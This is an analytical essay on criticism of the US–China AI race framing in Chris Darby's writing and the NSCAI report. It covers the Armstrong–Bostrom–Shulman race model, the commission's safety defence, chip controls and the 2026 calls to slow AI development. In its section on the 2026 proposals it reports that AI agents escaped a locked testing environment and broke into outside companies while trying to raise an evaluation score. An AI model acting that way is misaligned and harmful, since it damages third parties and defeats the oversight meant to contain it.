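# Criticism of the US–China AI race framing in Chris Darby's writing and the NSCAI report

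## What Darby and the commission argued

In 2020 and 2021 a group of American investors, technology executives and former officials argued that the United States was in a technology contest with China and had to organise itself to win. This "race framing" describes AI development as a contest that one country wins and the other loses. It appears in the writing of Chris Darby, then chief executive of the investment company In-Q-Tel, and in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), of which Darby was a member. Critics replied that the framing weakens AI safety (work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and unlikely to cause serious accidents), cooperation with China and safeguards for civil liberties. They also objected that the people who wrote it had a stake in the outcome. Nearly all of these critics were responding to the commission.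 Darby's own argument only partly overlaps with the commission's, and some of the criticism does not apply to him.

### Darby, In-Q-Tel and the commission

In-Q-Tel is a not-for-profit investor that the CIA created in 1999 to back technology startups useful to US security agencies. It was an early investor in Keyhole, whose software became the platform for Google Earth. Darby took over In-Q-Tel in September 2006 after working at the chipmaker Intel, according to a biography from the Office of Rep. Jim Himes (2020). By early 2020 its portfolio held about 500 companies. Darby left in 2023 and now runs venture investments at the investment firm Cerberus, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Christopher Darby*.

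Congress set up the commission through section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which gave it a defence focus from the start. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report quotes its task as advancing AI to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". The commission started small, as the headline of C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future of artificial intelligence?* (2019) suggests. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former Pentagon official, was vice chair. Executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also had seats. Inside Defense reported that Darby owed his seat to Senator Mark Warner, who had first put forward a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, before changing his mind.

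The commissioners voted to approve the final report on 1 March 2021. It ran to 756 pages, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. NSCAI described the result as a consensus. The commission closed that October.

### How a research budget turns into Chinese influence

Darby made his case twice under his own name. On 12 February 2020 he testified to a subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee, stressing that he spoke for himself and not for In-Q-Tel or the commission. He and Sarah Sewall, an In-Q-Tel executive and former under secretary of state, then published "The Innovation Wars" in the March/April 2021 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. By then the argument was to some extent a shared view at In-Q-Tel. In *The Real Security Innovation Gap* (2020), Sewall and Michael Vickers, another In-Q-Tel executive, had already written that the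 greatest risks lay in losing the lead in key technologies, not in defence capabilities as such.

Darby and Sewall's chain of causes begins with federal spending on research and development, which by their figures fell from 1.86 per cent of GDP in 1964 to 0.83 per cent in 1994. Corporate research nearly doubled as a share of GDP over the same period, but they objected that companies mostly improved what they already sold, whereas the government had paid for open-ended work with no product in view.

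Starting in 1964 makes the case look a little stronger than it is, because Washington was then paying for the race to the moon. Jim Himes, who chaired the 2020 hearing, put the federal share at under 1 per cent in 2018, which suggests that most of the fall happened before China became a serious technological competitor. Darby and Sewall's argument is better read as a claim that the United States was exposed when a rival emerged because it had already let a capacity run down.

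The next step in the argument concerns venture capital. Large companies cut back their own laboratories and bought startups instead, so the people who fund startups gained a big say in which technologies were developed. Venture funds have to show outsize returns within about ten years. Software companies can do that, but a chip company needs far more money up front and may take decades to pay off. In his written testimony, *The Unseen Conflict* (2020), Darby called American venture capital a "pattern recognition business" that backs whatever resembles its past successes. Such investors see university projects as too early and chip companies as too expensive. As a result, American chip startups were largely "fabless". They designed chips but owned no factory, and had to go to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea for advanced manufacturing. To show that a good investment isn't always a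 useful one, the testimony cites the American firm Accel's early stake in the Finnish maker of Angry Birds.

In this account, China funded what American investors avoided. Darby told the subcommittee that Chinese investors were not looking only for financial returns and were funding startups formed at American universities, which draw on $37 billion a year of federal research money. At home, Beijing pursued military-civil fusion, a policy of coordinating private companies, research bodies and the defence industry, and supported it with grants, loans, shared data and land. By the *Wall Street Journal*'s count, the telecoms equipment maker Huawei had received some $75 billion in state support. Darby and Sewall put China's share of global technology spending at under 5 per cent in 2000 and over 23 per cent in 2020, and expected China to overtake the United States by 2025 if the trend held.

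The argument then links market share to power. More and more technology is dual-use, meaning that both civilians and armed forces rely on it. A country that supplies other countries' phone networks, payment systems and power grids might gain a hold over them without fighting. Darby described these technologies as layers. Once a Chinese company has sold a 5G network, mobile payments and AI-enabled surveillance services are easy to add on top. In the transcript of the House Intelligence Committee's *Emerging Technologies and National Security* (2020), Representative Joaquin Castro asked him for the worst case if America "lost the race" on AI and other technologies. Darby pointed to Ecuador, which had bought a Chinese surveillance system. He added that Europe was moving to the Chinese payment apps WeChat and Alipay, so transactions would soon settle through Shanghai. He said a country with no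 place in such infrastructure would have no part in the conversation about norms and values.

This is the weakest part of the argument. Some of it is solid, especially the point that Chinese companies are legally required to cooperate with state intelligence. But the essay is much more careful here than the testimony was. The testimony had Europe's payments settling through Shanghai, while the essay says only that personal data "could" pass through the city. The essay also describes it as "conceivable" that foreigners' DNA would reach China's genomics library through Covid tests run by the Chinese company BGI. Darby and Sewall call China's infrastructure exports a "Trojan horse", but they name no case in which Beijing shut down or exploited a foreign network it had supplied. The danger may be real, but they describe an opportunity for Beijing and infer its intentions largely from the scale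 of the subsidies.

Two people at the hearing took a different position from Darby's but did not quite dispute it. Himes said in his opening remarks that "winning isn't everything". He pointed out that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb four years after the Manhattan Project, and that the most powerful AI would be about as easy to copy or steal as any other software. He wanted the United States to put its effort into ethics and international norms. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, said the strategy had to rest on "confidence in ourselves, not fear of others".

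Himes's point seriously weakens any argument that depends on keeping know-how secret. It weakens Darby's less, because his argument is about who has installed the network and who writes the standards, and those advantages can last after the know-how is no longer secret.

### What Darby and Sewall wanted Washington to pay for

Darby and Sewall wanted the government to first survey the state of technology worldwide, then choose a handful of priorities and stick to them. They suggested microelectronics and biotechnology as long-term priorities. They also proposed research facilities shared by companies, universities and government, and national data sets with better privacy protection.

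The central proposal was for the government to invest in companies directly, at the two stages where private money runs short:

- $100 million to $500 million a year for young companies, on the model of In-Q-Tel (the authors' own employer, as they disclosed);
- $1 billion to $5 billion a year for companies ready to expand, through a fund modelled on or attached to the US International Development Finance Corporation, a federal agency that invests in projects abroad.

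They preferred that the government buy shares in companies rather than give them grants, because taxpayers bear the loss when a grant-funded company fails and get no return when it succeeds. Owning shares lets the government recover some of its money and invest it again. Private investors could also invest alongside the government.

Darby and Sewall called this playing offence. They described bans on technology exports and limits on foreign investment as defence, and thought such measures could hurt American business without helping innovation.

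### The commission's version

NSCAI's *Final Report* raises a similar alarm and proposes a much larger programme. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Congress and the President that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. The report's executive summary said China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". People who quote this forecast tend to drop the condition.

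The commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the data systems, trained staff and purchasing rules to use AI widely. It asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which Schmidt and Work called a "modest down payment", and perhaps $35 billion to revive domestic chip manufacturing. The research figure seems to be annual, because the American Institute of Physics reported yearly targets of $32 billion for civilian AI research by 2026 and $8 billion for the Defense Department by 2025, which add up to $40 billion. Darby and Sewall's two funds would have cost at most $5.5 billion a year, less than a seventh of that. The comparison is rough, since Darby and Sewall also welcomed President Biden's plan to spend $300 billion on research into breakthrough technologies.

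Schmidt and Work also described the contest as a "values competition". They wrote that China's use of AI for surveillance and repression was a chilling precedent, and that democracies had to show another way of using the technology. Darby had similarly told Congress that the battle over technology would probably settle the norms people live by. The two versions hardly differ on this, and they also agree about chips and about the gap between laboratory and market. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* proposed a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, that would have tried to close this gap, which Darby had complained of a year earlier.

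### An innovation race and a military one

Darby and the commission differ on defence. Darby and Sewall wrote that defence capabilities were "little more than table stakes", the minimum a country needs to compete. They mainly criticised Washington for viewing Chinese technology in military terms and so overlooking 5G until it was too late. NSCAI's *The Final Report* devotes eight of its 16 chapters to "Defending America in the AI Era", though these include chapters on testing AI systems and on civil liberties as well as on warfare. The commission expected AI to be among the tools of first resort in future conflicts, and judged a global ban on autonomous weapons neither feasible nor in America's current interest. Darby's testimony and the essay contain nothing similar.

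Darby also gave AI less prominence than the commission did, which placed it at the centre of all the emerging technologies. In his written list of areas that needed government money, AI came fourth of five, with a note about talent and the instruction "See microelectronics". When Himes asked the witnesses where the country was underinvesting, Darby said that all roads led to microelectronics and biotech. Calling him an advocate of an AI race is a little imprecise, because he wanted to win a contest over industrial foundations, and AI was one of the things that would depend on them.

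The two also differ over why a lead matters. Darby valued the installed network and the influence that comes with it. NSCAI added that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". If that is right, each month of delay does more harm than the last, and the pressure to hurry is much greater than in Darby's account. The commission also wanted to hold China back, with tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and a lead of at least two generations in chips. Darby and Sewall had little enthusiasm for such measures.

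### Which criticisms reach Darby

No published critic seems to have answered Darby by name, and the few responses to him are mostly friendly or neutral. Himes thanked him as a witness in the House Intelligence Committee's *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*. Taiwan's defence ministry published a translation of the essay, Darby and Sewall's *創新之戰* (2021). The closest thing to a critical reading is *The Innovation Wars* (2021), a note from the National Autonomous University of Mexico in which Pérez summarised the essay at length and took it as evidence of a kind of economic war, but did not try to rebut it. Criticism of the commission therefore applies to Darby's own writing only where he made the same claim.

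Darby is, if anything, more open to criticism than the commission on cooperation with China. He spoke of "winners and losers", and neither his testimony nor the essay proposes working with Beijing on anything. NSCAI recommended talks with competitors about AI and crisis stability, and wanted Russia and China to commit to human control over nuclear launches. The charge of self-interest can also apply to Darby personally, because he proposed public money for funds like the one he ran. Complaints about the commission's closed meetings do not apply to his writing.

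There is less evidence of Darby's views on civil liberties. He objected to Chinese surveillance, but he also told the House Intelligence Committee that it was reasonable to ask where foreign students' "loyalties lie", while agreeing that the country should stay welcoming. He is responsible for the commission's plans for AI in intelligence and policing only as one of 15 people who approved them.

The same goes for most of the AI safety criticism. The 2025 deadline, the position on autonomous weapons and the claim about first-mover advantages all come from the final report. Darby wrote nothing in the testimony or the essay about testing AI systems or keeping them under control, which a critic could fairly call an omission. He did urge the intelligence agencies to take more risks, but he was referring to their working culture and made an exception for areas where failure was unacceptable.

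## Whether racing weakens AI safety

The safety objection to race framing is mostly about incentives. A laboratory or an army that thinks second place would be a disaster has a reason to release a system before testing is finished and to keep its findings secret, even ones that would help a rival avoid an accident. It will also tend to put its best people on making systems more capable rather than on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Even if each side wants to be careful, it may skip some precautions because it expects the other side to.

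The claim that racing weakens AI safety is an argument against racing. Critics of the NSCAI also have to show that calling the contest a race makes it worse, since American and Chinese developers would have competed whatever the commission wrote. This second claim is harder to support, and critics often skip it.

### What critics told the commission

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence raised this objection before the commission finished its work. They answered its request for public comments on 30 September 2020 with *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They accepted much of the commission's case, writing that the United States should match Chinese investment with its own and "seek to retain its commercial and military edge in AI".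 But they worried that pursuing this edge would "drive reckless innovation".

The three groups were responding to particular passages in the commission's 2019 interim report. The commission wrote of an "ethical imperative to accelerate the fielding" of safe and reliable AI. It admitted a tension between fielding systems quickly and making sure they work, but warned against letting technical hurdles become "excuses for inaction". The groups feared that political and military incentives would cause speed to take priority. They asked the Defense Department to reward people who find faults in its systems, write safety standards into its purchasing rules, and make fast-track approval a rare exception. They also wanted testing to cover very unlikely but catastrophic failures, such as an accidental escalation of a conflict, and an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office to check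 the testing periodically.

Kelsey Piper criticised the final report in an April 2021 article for Vox. She too praised the commission's work, but she objected to the race framing and how it could affect safety. The two best-known safety criticisms of the commission therefore come from people who agreed with much of what it said. The groups, for example, agreed that AI mattered enormously for national security.

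### A model of the race

The three groups cited *Racing to the Precipice*, a short mathematical paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), to support the point that premature deployment could compromise safety. The paper models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by dropping enough of them. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

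The other factor is enmity (*e*), which measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The team therefore doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but every precaution it takes makes it easier to overtake. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team has to set its own slightly below *s* − Δ to overtake, so its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the fraction of the payoff a team loses when the other team wins. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which happens when *s* is above Δ/*e*. So the leader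 picks a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1, and the probability of disaster is one minus that level.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. Halve the enmity and safety rises to 0.4, so the risk falls to 60 per cent. The leader is no more skilled or conscientious than before. It can afford more precautions because its rival is less desperate to overtake it. The same formula gives the risk for larger leads:

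| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

Both sides of the dispute can cite this model. If talk of winners and losers makes each country more afraid of the other's success, it raises the enmity, *e*, and the critics are right that it adds to the danger. The commission also wanted more research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and if those measures lengthen the American lead, Δ, they reduce the danger. Doubling the lead reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the enmity. But one policy may increase both, and if a campaign to pull ahead doubled the lead and the enmity, the risk would not change.

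The model gives the commission less support on the number of competitors. In the model, when teams know each other's capabilities, adding more teams always increases the risk. Several American companies are trying to beat each other, so the United States is not a single team. How cautious an American company can be may depend on its lead over domestic rivals, and keeping chips from China does not widen that lead.

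A result from Armstrong and colleagues complicates the critics' case. In their model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread over a range as wide as the safety scale, their formulas give a 50 per cent risk when no capabilities are known and about 67 per cent when both teams know both capabilities. So openness isn't always safer. Sharing a method for preventing accidents should help, but learning that a rival is just behind can make a team rush.

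The model leaves out vague or mistaken estimates of capability and differing levels of hostility between particular teams, as its authors note. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that developers have some reason to be safe anyway, because an unsafe system may not work well. In the model, teams are more cautious when they know less about their rivals' capabilities. Governments may instead assume the worst about a rival whose capabilities they can't judge, which is why the three groups warned the commission that AI capabilities are harder to assess than conventional weapons.

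Two further assumptions matter more here. First, the model assumes that the race has a single finish line, after which being second is worth little to a hostile team. This resembles the commission's belief in first-mover advantages, but is hard to reconcile with Himes's view that others would soon copy a powerful AI. Second, the model does not link enmity, *e*, to what anyone says or writes. It seems plausible that hostile rhetoric raises enmity, but the critics have to add that claim themselves. The model is useful for showing the direction of the pressures, but its 80 per cent figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

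### The commission's defence

The commission's main answer was that unreliable AI won't help anyone win. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, which summarizes chapter 7 of the final report, argues that if systems are unreliable, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't pay for them. The commission took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people need good grounds for trusting a system before they depend on it, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. Commissioner Steve Chien called this "the critical issue" for getting AI into wide use, according to MeriTalk's *Feds offer recommendations on scaling AI*.

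The commission thought the testing methods for older systems were inadequate for AI and wanted an entirely new kind, with testing throughout a system's life. It asked for more federal research on making AI secure, robust and easier to interpret, and for "aggressive stress testing". It recommended that every national security agency and branch of the armed services have a full-time official responsible for these issues, that staff have a way to report irresponsible development, and that the most sensitive systems go through a special review. The recommendations had some influence. In its summary, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) quotes the commission's call for a new kind of testing.

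This makes it hard to say that the commission ignored safety. It covers much of what the three groups had asked for five months earlier, but the summary has no rule that fast-track approval should be exceptional and no specific requirement to test for rare catastrophes.

That omission points to a weakness in the argument. Buyers will reject a system that fails often, so speed and safety do go together to some extent when it comes to everyday reliability. But a system can pass its tests, perform well for a year and then fail once, very badly. Pressure from customers does little to prevent that kind of failure, and a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to take the risk. Most of chapter 7 is also addressed to the agencies that use AI, so it would do much less to restrain the companies that build the most capable systems, where competition is fiercest.

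Gilman Louie, a commissioner and In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, defended the report in Piper's article. He told her that an arms race was the wrong picture, that America nevertheless did not want to be second, and that researchers should not skip steps. A person can sincerely believe all of this, but the wish not to be second creates the temptation to skip steps, and asking researchers to resist that temptation does not remove it. Louie's position would be much stronger if an outside authority could stop a release, because researchers would then not have to rely on restraint. His position also fits poorly with the final report, which described a competition America must win.

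### The China argument in policy

The clearest attempt to lengthen the American lead came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced much of the work on the restrictions to a few officials and researchers. One was Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission and before that studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the race model. Some of the people who wanted to hold China back were evidently also worried about AI safety, and for them a longer lead could be a way to gain time.

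The critics have better evidence on whether anyone uses the time for safety. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Some opponents warned that it would help China. OpenAI argued more mildly that AI's importance for American competitiveness and national security called for federal regulation instead of state rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their use was. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The China argument was part of the campaign against SB 1047, but it would be an overstatement to say that it caused the veto.

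The Trump administration explicitly linked the race to deregulation. Its July 2025 strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, described a contest for global dominance and called for agencies to find and remove rules that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI funding. The plan also backed research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and federal work on evaluating them. This is roughly what one would expect if race framing harms binding limits (legal prohibitions or conditions on the use of AI) more than safety research, since a rule that might delay a product is much harder to present as part of winning than research is.

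Even so, it is hard to know how much the race framing contributed to weak rules. An administration that dislikes regulation would probably have cut rules without China, and companies have commercial reasons to oppose them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered another explanation. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who is nearly impossible to hurry, even while an army is cutting down his forest. On this view, regulation fell behind because legislatures act more slowly than AI advances.

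### The 2026 proposals to slow down

The argument gained a real example on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, and later said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development". A contributor to Tech Policy Press recounted in *AI systems are getting more powerful* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The contributor had helped set up a small team of evaluators that lacked the money and access to work inside the laboratories,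 and thought this gap had never closed.

The incident is good evidence that testing and containment had fallen behind capability. It is not evidence that China was the reason.

A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it gathered more than 1,200 signatures within about a day, some of them from senior executives. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) summarised their concern as intense competitive pressure combined with automation speeding up AI research. This is the mechanism that the commission's critics had warned about, and the signatories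 are better placed than most to know whether it exists because they work inside the race. Their testimony is weaker evidence of what causes the pressure, because the competitors they deal with every day are mainly other companies.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to improve their models more slowly. He too blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". But he kept much of the race framing, warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in The News International, 2026, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*). He also asked Washington to keep refusing to sell China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

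The replies argue that competition with China rules out a slowdown. Thiessen (2026), in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, relied on Chris Brose, the president of the defence technology firm Anduril. Brose reasoned that better AI helps to build still better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. He wanted as much care as possible, "but we cannot slow down". The commission made the same first-mover argument but allowed exceptions. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought his instinct was right.

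Brose's argument has a serious gap because it considers only how rapid self-improvement in AI would make falling behind more dangerous. If AI improves itself that quickly, rushing also becomes more dangerous, since a mistake in a poorly tested system could spread into its successors before anyone understood it. Brose would need to show that losing the lead is both more likely and worse than losing control of the technology.

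David Sacks, who had run AI and cryptocurrency policy for Trump, argued instead that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous, and that giving up some performance for reliability was a good trade anyway. 观察者网, a Shanghai news site, reported his remarks in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). OpenAI's pause in training supports his first point by showing that a company can stop for a while, and his second is close to the reasoning of chapter 7. But he assumes away the problem that the staff statement describes. A company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of doing so, and if a less careful rival takes its place, the world may be no safer.

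Other critics thought the emphasis on China was misplaced. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about commercial incentives and blamed a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two races, one among companies and one between the superpowers, with no meaningful regulation of either. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors debated whether the greatest risks come from the race between the superpowers or from the uncertain period before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

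These events can't separate the effect of the race framing from the effect of the competition itself. That would take something like an experiment in which some people read about AI as a race with China, others read the same facts without that framing, and researchers compare the two groups' support for safety rules. Even a clear result among ordinary voters might not apply to the officials and executives who decide when to release a system.

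Race framing and demands for safety can go together, which counts against the simplest version of the objection, that people who think in terms of a race will neglect safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He reported that a White House accord had recommended steps similar to his earlier proposal for placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. In the same essay he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", in part because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

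But the framing limits that caution. Amodei's September plan, as 观察者网 reports it, would let democratic countries slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. This resembles the race model, in which the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. It also means that a national lead doesn't make anyone safer by itself. American companies have to agree, or the government has to require them, to use part of that lead for testing instead of competing with each other, and opponents of such rules often use arguments about China. If Chinese developers narrow the gap, the plan allows less caution unless Beijing also agrees to slow down.

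## Whether the framing blocks cooperation with China

If American caution depends partly on Beijing, it matters whether talk of a race makes Beijing harder to deal with. Critics of the commission think it does. In their account, American officials who expect a race fund military AI and restrict exports to China. Chinese officials see a threat and respond with programmes of their own, which the Americans take as proof that they were right. Anyone in either capital who proposes an agreement then looks naive, and the two countries end up in a race even if they weren't in one at the start. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and it can happen without anyone wanting a conflict.

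Denise Garcia's *Artificial Intelligence Wars* (2021) appeared on the website of the Toda Institute, a peace research body, four weeks after the final report. Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, accused the commission of copying a Cold War strategy that had already failed. Racing an adversary had left the world with 70,000 nuclear weapons, most of which governments later dismantled, and she thought the money would do more good against pandemics and climate disasters. That May, she added in *Nature* (*Stop the Emerging AI Cold War*, 2021) that China and the United States are both badly exposed to climate change and could begin cooperating on it.

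The Cold War is an awkward example for her, because Washington and Moscow raced and negotiated at the same time. Treaties between them account for much of the later fall in warheads. The rivalry slowed and limited those treaties but didn't prevent them.

There is some direct evidence, though only anecdotal, that advocates of agreement lose standing at home, which is the step in the loop that is hardest to observe. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists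 in 2026, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

The effect of American chip controls is easier to measure. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that two waves of controls, one under each of the last two presidents, had pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Before 2023, the American company Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. In 2025, Chinese firms supplied nearly 41 per cent of it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser when the second wave began, disputes the cause. He argues in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) that Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top priority and spent heavily on them before anyone considered the controls.

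The two agree more than they seem to, since Chan also traces the Chinese effort back decades. They disagree about how much the controls sped it up. Market share can't settle that, because Chinese buyers would have turned to local suppliers anyway once Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips. If there is a loop, US actions drive it more than the race framing does. That makes the objection more serious for the commission, which wanted tighter controls, than for Darby.

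### The ban on autonomous weapons

The commission's clearest refusal to cooperate concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Michael Klare, who writes about arms control, described the commission's reasoning in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (2021), based on a January 2021 draft. The commissioners held that these weapons could comply with the laws of war if properly designed and tested, so a ban would deprive the United States of something useful. They also expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be "empty ones", so a ban would put the United States at a disadvantage to rivals that ignored it.

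Garcia answered that about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". A later pledge added that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a killing, and that an arms race would destabilise the world and give governments a powerful instrument of oppression. Most countries wanted international rules, she wrote, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a prohibition. In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, Klare similarly objected that the commissioners wanted to race ahead with these weapons while promising to do so ethically.

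These are good reasons to want a ban that everyone obeys, but they don't deal with cheating, which was the commission's main point. A ban could be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which inspectors can count, because the difference between a drone that needs permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a software setting. The problem looks harder still given Garcia's observation in *Nature* (2021) that AI, unlike nuclear arms, is already everywhere in civilian life. Her best reply is that an arms race would harm every country, which would give Russia and China their own reasons to comply, though a government that expects to be good at making these weapons may disagree.

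The commission's position has a problem too, because the same commissioners wanted Russia and China to promise that humans would control nuclear launches. If Russian and Chinese promises are empty, it is odd to ask for that one. The commission could sensibly reply that neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep the promise out of self-interest. But then any agreement should be judged by whether the other side has its own reason to keep it, and that could differ from one kind of autonomous weapon to another. The commission proposed international standards for developing, testing and using the weapons, but it didn't explain why every binding limit would fail just because a general ban might.

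### What the commission offered Beijing

Critics often leave out how much contact with China the commission wanted. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a summary of chapter 9, lists White House leadership and principles for continued cooperation with competitors as the two "prerequisites for winning". The commissioners thought the two countries' researchers, suppliers and investors were too closely connected to separate without hurting Americans. They wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research" if it limited the separation to a few sensitive sectors. Klein's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* gives equal weight to this refusal to decouple and the call to compete.

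Chapter 9 also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. Its purposes were to find joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and to let each side raise concerns about particular uses of technology. The first purpose is almost exactly what Garcia asked for in *Nature* two months later. Preventing AI accidents was not a stated purpose, although the second could have covered it.

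Chapter 4 went further on war. Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarised it in Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence*. The commission wanted human control of nuclear launches and talks with Russia and China about crisis stability, meaning how to keep a confrontation from turning into a war that neither side intended. The worry was that if commanders on both sides rely on AI, the fighting may move too fast for anyone to understand, and one system's response can set off the other's.

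Much of this came from arms control experts who met the commission's representatives in November 2020. They asked for the nuclear commitment, the talks, and automatic "tripwires" to stop a system from escalating without human approval. Klare, an arms control advocate and one of the commission's harshest critics, reported that all of these ideas entered the final report in some form.

The United States and China later adopted part of the commission's nuclear proposal. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission had sought this commitment from both China and Russia, but Russia was not a party, and the two leaders announced no way of checking compliance. The commission deserves little credit, since others wanted the same thing. Still, the statement came two years after Washington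 imposed its broadest chip controls, so intense competition evidently did not rule out an agreement of this kind.

In The Nation, Klare predicted that universities would become outposts of the Defense Department and that exchanges with China would end, although he acknowledged in the same article that the commission opposed cutting all scientific links. His narrower warning about Chinese scholars was stronger. The commission wanted stricter visa checks on researchers from institutions connected to the Chinese military and closer financial monitoring of American academics with Chinese ties. Klare found it hard to imagine anyone doing this without systematically discriminating against Chinese scholars.

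Some later evidence fits his fear. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, wrote in *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that visa crackdowns and immigration enforcement were deterring students. He cited an analysis by *The Economist* of researchers at the leading AI conference who had taken their first degrees in China. The share who had stayed there rose from a third in 2019 to more than two-thirds in 2025. Better jobs in China must explain part of that change, and the figures don't measure discrimination. The commission also wanted immigration reform to attract more skilled people. But officials can adopt the vetting without the reform, which leaves the United States with fewer of the researchers the commission wanted it to attract.

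### Which race China is running

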